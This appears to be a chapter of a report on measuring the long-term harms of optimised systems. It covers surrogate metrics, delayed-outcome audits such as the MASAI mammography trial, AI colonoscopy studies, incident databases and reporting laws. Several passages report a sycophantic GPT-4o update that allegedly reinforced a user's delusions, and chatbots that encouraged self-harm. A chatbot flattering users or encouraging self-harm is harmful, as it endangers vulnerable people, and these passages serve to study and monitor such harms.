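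Optimisation makes this more likely because it searches for anything that raises the short-term measure, including ways nobody had tried when the historical data were collected. A participant in the 2026 workshop gave the example of a company that finds that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and starts sending a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer mean that people liked the product. The GPT-4o update may have made return visits a weaker sign of usefulness in much the same way.

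Past experiments also contain few examples of harm. Companies usually stop a test quickly when the results are obviously bad, so most of their long experiments involve changes that looked good or had small effects. A surrogate can predict the long-term effects of these changes very well and still be useless for a change with an unusually large gain, because no past experiment had a gain close to that size.

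It therefore makes sense to save long holdouts for changes that work in a new way or have the largest predicted gains, and to rely on surrogates for routine ones. When the long-term results arrive, the company can test the surrogacy assumption by comparing people who had the same short-term measures but used different versions. If those on the new version did worse in the long term, the surrogate didn't capture the full effect, and the company should stop using it for similar changes. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that even a few long experiments are valuable for testing surrogates.

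## Delayed-outcome audits: following decided cases to their results

A surrogate is a forecast that an organisation can eventually check against what happened. A delayed-outcome audit checks a system's decisions in the same way. The auditor takes a group of cases the system helped decide, such as loan applications or X-rays, and finds out months or years later how each one turned out.

### How to carry out an audit

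1. Choose the cases and the outcome before looking at any results. Otherwise it is tempting to try several outcomes and report the one that looks best.
2. Record both what the system advised and what people did. If a doctor overruled the software and the patient did badly, the auditor needs to know whose judgement was wrong.
3. Link each case to outside records, such as those of other hospitals, a cancer registry or a credit bureau. A patient whom one hospital sent home too early may turn up at another.
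4. Wait, and follow every case for the same length of time.
5. Compare the results with what would have happened without the system. The best comparison is a random group of cases that people decided without it.

Some cases will still be unresolved when the audit ends, and treating them as successes makes the system look better than it is. Suppose a lender audits 1,000 two-year loans, of which it made 600 two years ago and 400 one year ago. In their first year, 12 of the older loans and eight of the newer ones defaulted. Another 35 of the older loans defaulted in their second year. Dividing all 55 defaults by 1,000 loans gives 5.5%, but the newer loans haven't yet had a second year in which to default. It is better to calculate each year's risk from the loans that reached it:

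1 − (1 − 20 ÷ 1,000) × (1 − 35 ÷ 588) ≈ 7.8%

This assumes that the newer loans will behave like the older ones, which is wrong if the lender has since lowered its standards. If the auditor loses track of some people, the simplest honest approach is to calculate the result twice, once as if they had all done badly and once as if none had.

### Finding out about refused cases

An audit of approved loans still can't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. The lender can find out by approving a small random share of the people it would normally refuse. This share can be smaller for applicants who missed the cutoff by more, since lending to them will probably cost more. For example, the lender might approve 10% of those who narrowly missed it and only 2% of those who missed it by a long way.

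The analyst then has to weight the results, because each loan stands for a different number of refused people:

estimated default rate = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (*y* ÷ *p*)

Here *N* is the number of people the model refused, and the sum covers those who got a loan anyway. For each of them, *y* is 1 if they defaulted and 0 if not, and *p* is the chance they had of getting a loan. Someone with a 2% chance counts as 50 people in the sum.

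| Invented figures | Just missed the cutoff | Missed it by a long way |
|---|---|---|
| People the model refused | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a loan anyway | 10% | 2% |
| Loans | 100 | 20 |
| Defaults | 8 | 4 |
| Estimated defaults if all had got loans | 8 ÷ 0.10 = 80 | 4 ÷ 0.02 = 200 |

The estimated default rate for all 2,000 people is 280 ÷ 2,000, or 14%. Without the weights it would be lower, 12 ÷ 120 or 10%, because most of the loans went to the safer group. The 95% confidence interval for the 14% is wide, roughly 5% to 23%. One more default among the 20 riskiest borrowers would raise the estimate by 2.5 percentage points.

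The experiment may cost less than a lender fears. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $800, as in the earlier example, the 100 loans near the cutoff made $2,800 and the other 20 lost $1,600. The lender has also learned that its cutoff is probably too strict, although 100 loans are too few to be sure.

Random approval isn't always acceptable. It harms borrowers who can't repay as well as the lender, and no court should release dangerous defendants at random. But an insurer could, with little risk to patients, approve a random share of the treatments it would otherwise refuse. It would learn more than a lender, because medical records also show what happens to the patients it refuses.

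Comparing lenient and strict loan officers, as described earlier, can provide similar evidence without an experiment. If a lenient officer approves 20 more applicants than a strict one and has two more defaults, about 10% of the extra borrowers defaulted. This assumes that the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one did. A lender with automated decisions can recreate this variation by randomly assigning applications to slightly different cutoffs, which affects only borderline applicants.

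The lender can also look for refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere and check with a credit bureau whether they repaid. This is cheap, but applicants whom another lender accepted may be better risks than those nobody would accept. The second lender may also have charged them more, which makes default more likely. These two errors push in opposite directions, but they won't necessarily cancel out.

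### Breast screening in Sweden

The best example of a delayed-outcome audit in medicine is probably the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme, and MASAI tested whether software could safely reduce that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

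The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists were to look at the image before turning the marks on.

The team recorded what radiologists did with the software's advice. It had told them to recall women in roughly the highest-risk 1% for further tests unless the software had made an obvious mistake, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. The software failed to analyse 342 mammograms in the AI group, and the team still counted those women in that group, as an audit should.

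| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total cancers | 420 | 355 |

Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, an increase of 29%. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings, with almost no increase in false alarms. If the trial had stopped there, it would have counted as a success on every metric a hospital is likely to track.

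But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and a woman who has one may go through surgery and radiotherapy for nothing. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and it raises the detection rate just as much as finding a dangerous cancer in time.

The types of cancer gave some early evidence. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into the surrounding tissue, and 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not. Hernström and colleagues were reassured that AI did not find more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, which are among the most likely to be harmless. However, their figures show that 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

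A stronger test was to wait and count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. The number should have fallen if AI had found dangerous cancers early, and stayed the same if it had found only harmless ones. Before the trial began, the team had made this the main outcome, with a margin of 20%, and calculated that it needed 100,000 women.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The 95% confidence interval was 0.65 to 1.18, so AI narrowly met the non-inferiority limit of 1.20.

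ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries the journal's press release, says that AI reduced these later diagnoses by 12%. The trial doesn't establish that. A difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction of that size. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than two centimetres (38 against 48) or of a more aggressive subtype (43 against 59). These numbers are small too, but it is encouraging that they all point the same way.

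Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This is a less reassuring figure than it looks, because overdiagnosis raises it. The calculation is

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

If radiologists in the standard group had found 65 more cancers, all harmless, their sensitivity would have risen to (262 + 65) ÷ (355 + 65), or 77.9%, without helping any patients.

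Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, a difference of 65. Chance probably explains part of it. Some of the rest may be cancers that standard screening would have found in the next round, when they were larger and harder to treat, and some may be overdiagnosis. The women's later screenings should help separate these explanations, because the next round can't find cancers that AI already found early.

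MASAI shows fairly convincingly that AI can save radiologists a lot of work without much increase in missed cancers. It doesn't yet show how many women benefit from the additional diagnoses. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also tested one AI product with one type of mammography machine in one country, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

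### AI-assisted colonoscopy

The evidence on colonoscopy is less settled. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers. AI software draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a growth.

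Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in the first, with 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the second, with 1,058. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed bowel cancer or died of it. The gain in the first trial was mostly in adenomas smaller than a centimetre, which count the same as large ones in the detection rate.

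*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, says it is unclear whether finding more tiny growths reduces deaths. It also cites a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which may cause patients worry and laboratory costs without preventing cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* points to large ongoing studies for evidence on whether better detection leads to fewer cancers and deaths. These studies will take a long time because an adenoma usually takes years to become a cancer.

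Another worry is that doctors may lose skill when they use AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

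| Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

Both rates in the last two rows were lower than the rate before AI arrived. Comparing only those two rows would miss this decline and suggest that AI raised detection by about three percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it. If they are right, part of the benefit in randomised trials may come from doctors in the control group performing worse because they are used to AI. A comparison between days with and without AI can't detect this, so an auditor also needs figures from before the system arrived.

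The study does not prove that this happened. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists and carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these are the adenomas that matter most for cancer.

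Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill in a larger study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
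|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors work without the software. The Norwegian study also left out growths smaller than five millimetres, which a less attentive doctor is perhaps most likely to miss, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Its evidence on experienced doctors is better. Their odds of finding a growth after they stopped using AI were 0.93 times their odds before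 they started (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is hard to reconcile with a lasting effect as large as the Polish figure of 0.69.

The Polish question is more relevant, though, for a hospital that uses AI every day. The hospital needs to know how its doctors perform on the day the software fails, before they have had time to readjust.

### When predictions change the treatment

Even a complete record of outcomes can mislead if the model affected who got treatment. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, consider a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Doctors see the prediction and decide whether to book a follow-up appointment after five days. As with the heart attack model described earlier, treatment that works will make the model's warnings look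 like false alarms.

In an invented example, the model predicts that 200 patients will probably return unless they get a follow-up. Of these, 100 are severely ill and 100 are moderately ill, and the follow-up halves a patient's risk of returning.

| Invented figures | Severely ill | Moderately ill | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a warning | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Risk of return without follow-up | 60% | 30% | 45% |
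| Got a follow-up | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Of these, returned | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Got no follow-up | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Of these, returned | 12 | 18 | 30 |

Of the 200 warnings, 60 were followed by a return, a raw accuracy of 30%. This understates the warnings' accuracy because the follow-ups prevented some returns. Among the 80 patients without a follow-up, 30 returned, or 37.5%. That figure is still too low because doctors gave most of the severely ill patients a follow-up, which left these 80 healthier than the whole group.

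The remedy is the same weighting as for the refused loans. A severely ill patient had a 20% chance of getting no follow-up, so each of the 12 who returned counts as five. A moderately ill patient had a 60% chance, so each of the 18 counts as 1.67. The estimate is

(12 ÷ 0.20 + 18 ÷ 0.60) ÷ 200 = 90 ÷ 200 = 45%

which is the correct figure. It also shows that 90 of these patients would have returned without any follow-ups, so the appointments prevented 30 returns.

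As with loans, the weights work only if every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. Feng and colleagues note that this condition is more likely to fail as the model becomes more accurate. The hospital must also know everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' results. If doctors booked follow-ups for people who looked frail, and frailty isn't in the records, the weights will be wrong and the hospital won't be able to detect the error from the data.

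A hospital can avoid the second problem by choosing treatments at random with known probabilities. These probabilities can favour the treatment the model recommends, so a high-risk patient might have an 80% chance of a follow-up. Otherwise, the hospital has to estimate the probabilities from its records, so it must observe how doctors respond to the model for a while before monitoring can begin.

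Feng and colleagues combined these corrections with CUSUM charts and simulated a model that suddenly became less accurate. An alarm that ignored treatment was sometimes among the slowest and sometimes the fastest, but it was fastest largely because the model's apparent accuracy had dropped as soon as doctors began to act on it. The best method, which needed no weights, used a model that predicts each patient's risk with and without a follow-up. It compared the prediction for the treatment the patient actually got with the result, and looked for groups in which the predictions were overconfident.

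Randomising treatment sped up detection when the model had become inaccurate for patients who got a follow-up, but slowed it down when the model had become inaccurate for those who didn't, because it left fewer of those patients to learn from. These results come from simulations in which the researchers knew the truth, so a real hospital shouldn't expect to do as well.

Adjusted accuracy also measures only whether the predictions are right. A hospital could use a model with perfect adjusted accuracy to withhold treatment from the people who need it, as in the self-fulfilling predictions described earlier. To learn whether patients are better off, the hospital has to compare their outcomes with those of patients whose doctors don't use the model.

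### Delay, consent and the choice of outcome

MASAI's first participants had their mammograms in April 2021, and the results on interval cancers came out nearly five years later. The trial used version 1.7.0 of its software, and a hospital that buys the product now will probably get a newer version. Lund University's announcement of the results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, says that many Swedish regions had already started to introduce AI-supported screening. When they decided, they had the earlier results on detection and workload but not the interval-cancer results, which tested whether more dangerous cancers were being missed.

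A hospital can partly make up for this by running each new version on old mammograms from women whose later health it knows. This quickly shows whether the new version would have given high scores to the women who turned out to have cancer. It can't show how radiologists would have responded to those scores, and in MASAI they often overruled the software. An audit of an old version does include people's responses, so it is still useful when people work with the new version in much the same way. It is less useful for a chatbot whose manner changes every few months.

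Linking records is easier in some countries than in others. The Swedish ethics authority let MASAI enrol women without written consent, provided they could opt out, and only 172 of 106,106 did. The team then matched participants with the regional cancer registry and checked by hand the medical records of the more than 2,000 women whom radiologists had recalled. In Poland, two researchers spent seven months collecting data from written reports of the colonoscopies.

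If an auditor has to ask each person for permission, many won't reply, and those who do may not be typical. In the Norwegian colonoscopy study, a national registry supplied the doctors' findings, but only 47% of patients returned a questionnaire about their experience. A chatbot company would find it much harder to get permission, since few users would want it to look up their hospital records.

Someone also has to pay for these audits, and a company has little reason to do so unless a regulator or a customer demands one. Public funds and a cancer charity paid for MASAI.

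Even an auditor who waits for outcomes may end up measuring another proxy. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". It is better than the number of cancers found at screening, because diagnosing more harmless tumours doesn't in itself change it. But a fall in interval cancers saves lives only if earlier treatment helps the women whose cancers are found sooner. A trial that counted deaths would settle this, but it would probably need far more women and at least another decade.

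Similarly, a borrower may have avoided default by skipping meals or borrowing from relatives, which a credit record wouldn't show. An auditor could ask a random sample of borrowers about this after two years. Their answers would be less precise than a credit record, but they would address directly whether repaying the loan caused hardship.

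## Incident databases and duties to report

An audit needs someone who has access to the records and is willing to look for harm. People outside an organisation usually lack that access, but they can collect cases that are already known. Several public collections, called incident databases, record harms from AI, and a few laws require companies to report harms to a regulator. The databases and reporting laws both work best when a harm has a known victim and date, which harms that improve a metric seldom have.

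### How an incident enters the AI Incident Database

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), modelled on incident databases in aviation and computer security. Anyone can submit a case by entering a link to a source, usually a news article, with its text, author and date. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read.

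An editor then decides whether the case belongs. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions:

- Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
- Does the source establish that an AI system was involved?
- Did the system help to cause the harm?
- Was there real harm, or near harm that only something outside the system prevented?
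- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The third question is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If a source describes a danger or a general pattern but no qualifying event, editors file it as an "issue" instead of an incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed this category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because a backlog of such material had built up in the two years after the database opened.

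Each source becomes a "report", and each event becomes an "incident" with its own number, so one incident can have many reports. Editors add a later lawsuit or fine over the same event to the existing incident. If the same system does similar harm again for similar reasons, they can record the new event as a "variant". Editors write a short description of the incident and tag the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system, the people harmed and the system itself. They add broad tags beside specific ones, such as "law firms" beside the name of a firm, so researchers can find comparable cases. They don't rule on whether an allegation is true.

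### Three other collections

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software gathers news stories, and language models sort them into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it plausibly could. A third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also covers matters such as job losses and misleading marketing, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a much older database of reports on medical devices, called MAUDE.

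| Collection | Size | Where the cases come from |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1,460 incidents in spring 2026; numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November | Submissions that editors check |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026 | News stories that software selects and classifies |
| AIAAIC | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024 | Public sources that people classify |
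| FDA device reports | More than two million a year, on devices of all kinds | Manufacturers, hospitals, doctors and patients |

The OECD's total is the least useful as a count of harms. Its entries for 10 November 2026 include a forecast that Germany may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The software also processes only four days of news at a time, so a follow-up article a week later can become a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

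Human editors make fewer mistakes of this kind but have their own biases. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that people classify the same harm differently, and recommends regular audits of the databases. The sources are a bigger problem, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AIID, almost all of them through reports in English. Famous companies also attract more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US financial regulator, and found OpenAI linked to more incidents than any company that files there except Google's parent, Alphabet. Some of that must be because so many people use ChatGPT and write about it.

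The FDA's database depends less on the press, because the law requires manufacturers to report when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so. But US law excludes much administrative software from its definition of a medical device, including programs that analyse past claims to predict future use of care, or that determine eligibility for benefits. This exclusion seems to cover both the cost-predicting algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied and nH Predict, the tool in the UnitedHealthcare lawsuit.

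A covered device can also do harm that no one has a reason to report. If a hospital uses an accurate survival model to withhold treatment, the software hasn't malfunctioned, and the patients die of the illness they already had. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing their safety.

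### Why harms that look like success go unrecorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to reach a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, make a record, and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If half the harms reaching each filter passed it, only 1.6% would get through all six (0.5⁶). If only a tenth passed each of the first two filters and half passed each of the rest, the share would fall to 0.06%.

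A harm that improves a metric tends not to pass those first two filters. For example, a rejected borrower doesn't know that another model would have approved the loan, and a rising metric gives the lender no reason to check.

Even if somebody does check, they may be unable to name a single victim. Suppose a product has 10 million users, and a change to it raises the share who develop some problem, such as severe insomnia, from 1.0% to 1.2% a year. That is 20,000 extra cases, on top of the 100,000 that would have occurred anyway. If the change prevented no cases, the chance that it caused any particular person's insomnia is

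(1.2 − 1.0) ÷ 1.2 ≈ 17%

An editor who asks whether each of the 120,000 users with insomnia would probably have had it without the change must answer yes every time, so the test misses all 20,000 people the change harmed. The answer would be no only if the change more than doubled the risk. A randomised comparison with about 43,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the same harm.

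Such a comparison might still not lead to a recorded incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an issue until someone can trace the underlying cases. The rule is reasonable for a database of events, which would otherwise fill up with research papers. But the best evidence for a thinly spread harm is a statistical disparity, which the database doesn't count as an incident on its own. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that harms "unfolding as ordinary administration" may be underrepresented.

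Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't widely spoken. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD databases. It warns that dependency, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems rarely produce a single event to report, so they are probably undercounted. Every incident reached the databases through an adult or an institution, such as a journalist, litigant or regulator, and none of the records included a child's own account.

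### How late the entries come

Some of the cases in earlier sections did reach the databases, usually long after the harm began.

*Incident 124* in the AI Incident Database (AIID) concerns the cost-predicting algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs. Editors dated it 24 October 2019, the day the study appeared in *Science*, but the patients in the study had received their care between 2013 and 2015. Researchers with access to a hospital's records noticed the problem first, and the AIID opened to the public about a year after they published. The case is close to the line between an incident and an issue, since the evidence was a statistical disparity. It probably qualifies as an incident because the researchers examined an identifiable group of patients at one hospital.

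UnitedHealthcare's denials appear in more than one incident entry. AI Incident Database's *Medicare Advantage Plan Patients* lists Incident 608, dated 28 February 2023, with 21 reports. Its description relies on a lawsuit that families filed that November, so editors must have written it after that, though the company's denial rates for post-acute care had been climbing since 2020. The description also repeats the complaint's dubious 90% error rate. According to AI Incident Database's *Report 2842*, an investigation by the news site STAT has a different incident number because it centred on one elderly woman. OECD's *UnitedHealthcare Faulty AI Denial Lawsuit Advances in Federal Court* (2025) dates from February 2025, when a judge's ruling made news. In all of these entries, patients, their families and reporters drew attention to the denials.

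The record on GPT-4o is similar. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026. One is an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a Californian man's delusions before he attempted suicide. Editors dated the incident 28 March 2025, a month before OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic update, so they added it more than a year after the alleged harm. Users had complained in public long before the entry appeared, and some had sent OpenAI's leaders worryingly enthusiastic emails.

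The same batch includes a claim that pricing software helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices. The incident is dated June 2022, four years before the entry was added. If the claim is true, each station's profit margin would have improved because its customers were overcharged.

Editors also add reports of sudden injuries late. One entry in the batch concerns a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023, to which an AI navigation system allegedly contributed. But delay matters less for an accident that doctors noticed at the time than for a harm that continues until somebody finds it.

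### Finding failure types and clusters

None of these entries could have given the company concerned an early warning, but they can still warn others. A hospital that read about the cost algorithm in 2019 could have checked whether its own software used spending as a stand-in for illness.

A team can also use the databases to choose counter-metrics. In July 2026, for example, automated moderation at the messaging service Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. A moderation team judged by the number of accounts it removed would have counted every ban as a success. A counter-metric could be the share of a random sample of bans that independent reviewers would reverse. Such cases may become easier to find, since MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to sort AIID reports by five classification schemes. The team shouldn't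 judge a failure's importance by how often it appears in the databases, though. Atherton put 27 of the 148 new incidents under scams and impersonation and only five under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms.

A database can also flag an unusual cluster. Drug regulators have long faced the same difficulty with reports of side effects, which arrive unevenly and without a count of everyone who took the drug. One of their standard tools is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the share of one product's reports that concern a given harm with the share for other products:

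PRR = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)]

| Invented numbers of reports | Delusions | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | *a* = 30 | *b* = 170 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | *c* = 40 | *d* = 760 | 800 |

Delusions make up 15% of the reports about Chatbot X and 5% of those about the others, so the PRR is 3. A common rule in drug safety is to investigate when the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. This statistic measures how surprising the difference would be if only chance were at work. Here it is about 25, so somebody should investigate Chatbot X.

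The ratio doesn't show that Chatbot X is more dangerous, because the table doesn't include user counts. If X has 100 million users and the others have 50 million between them, X has 0.3 reported cases of delusion per million users and the others have 0.8, so X has the lower reported rate despite its PRR of 3. Even with user counts, the true rates would be unknown, because most people who are harmed never file a report.

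The PRR can even rise when a system gets safer and fall when it gets more harmful. If X's developer fixed other faults and reports of other harms fell from 170 to 70, the PRR would double to 6 with no additional reports of delusions. If 400 people instead reported some new, unrelated harm, the PRR would fall to 1 and the warning would disappear.

A cluster may also come from how the database's compilers search for incidents. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's list concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated videos around its election and then searched the local press for older cases. The search improved the database, but a PRR calculated by country would have flagged Kosovo as a hotspot.

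To estimate a rate, analysts need a separate figure for how many people were exposed. Mengesha and colleagues attempted this for US conversations in which people sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching incidents in the AIID rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. From OpenAI's published percentages and estimates of chatbot use, the team calculated the totals behind them:

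| Estimates for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, the number of bad conversations rose by about two-thirds while their share fell by almost half. The totals are probably too high, because the team applied failure rates from deliberately difficult test conversations to all conversations of this kind. It also assumed that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. After roughly allowing for errors in the inputs, the team gave a 59% chance that use had risen while the harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both had risen. The data couldn't settle the question in the remaining 31%. Even so, the estimates show that a rise from two incidents to 12 can establish little.

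### California's SB 53

Incident databases depend on volunteers and reporters, but a law can require the company that holds the data to report incidents. Practitioners repeatedly told Rao and colleagues that they wanted guidance on monitoring incidents, but lawmakers have mostly focused on disasters.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or notify an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include injuries resulting from the loss of control or theft of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk".

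The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that evades human control. A sycophantic chatbot wouldn't meet this definition. If it slightly raised the risk of suicide among hundreds of millions of users, more than 50 people might die, but the deaths would result from separate conversations over many months. The law doesn't cover credit models, insurers' algorithms or feeds unless they involve a frontier model, and even then their ordinary harms wouldn't count. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in 2027 and is about as narrow.

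### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers more everyday systems. Those it classes as "high-risk" include credit scoring and many medical devices, but not ordinary social media feeds. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them.

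These duties don't yet apply in practice. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A serious incident means a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Refusing loans to 930 people who would have repaid them is not in itself a serious incident. The lender might have to report the refusals if they amounted to unlawful discrimination, but someone would first have to notice the discrimination. Article 72 should help because it makes monitoring compulsory, but Mengesha and colleagues point out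 that it doesn't specify how providers should analyse the data. A provider that monitored only accuracy and the default rate could miss the harm while believing that it was complying.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, to track and report serious incidents. Flattery alone wouldn't qualify, but a user's hospitalisation might, if the developer knew of it and thought its model was a likely cause. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. If a company has to report only the harms it knows about, it has a reason not to look for them unless the law also requires it to.

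Reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish them. Outside researchers may therefore learn little from them.

Europe's older rules for medical devices include a better model for harms spread thinly across many people. Under Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain non-serious incidents and expected side effects if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. A rise in frequency from 1.0% to 1.2% could trigger a report without anyone proving what happened to a particular patient. But the manufacturer must be counting the right events, and deaths among untreated patients might not look like side effects of a prediction.

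### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to covering harms that raise engagement. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. The companies that run them must assess the systemic risks of their services, including serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being. They must do this at least once a year, and also before releasing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

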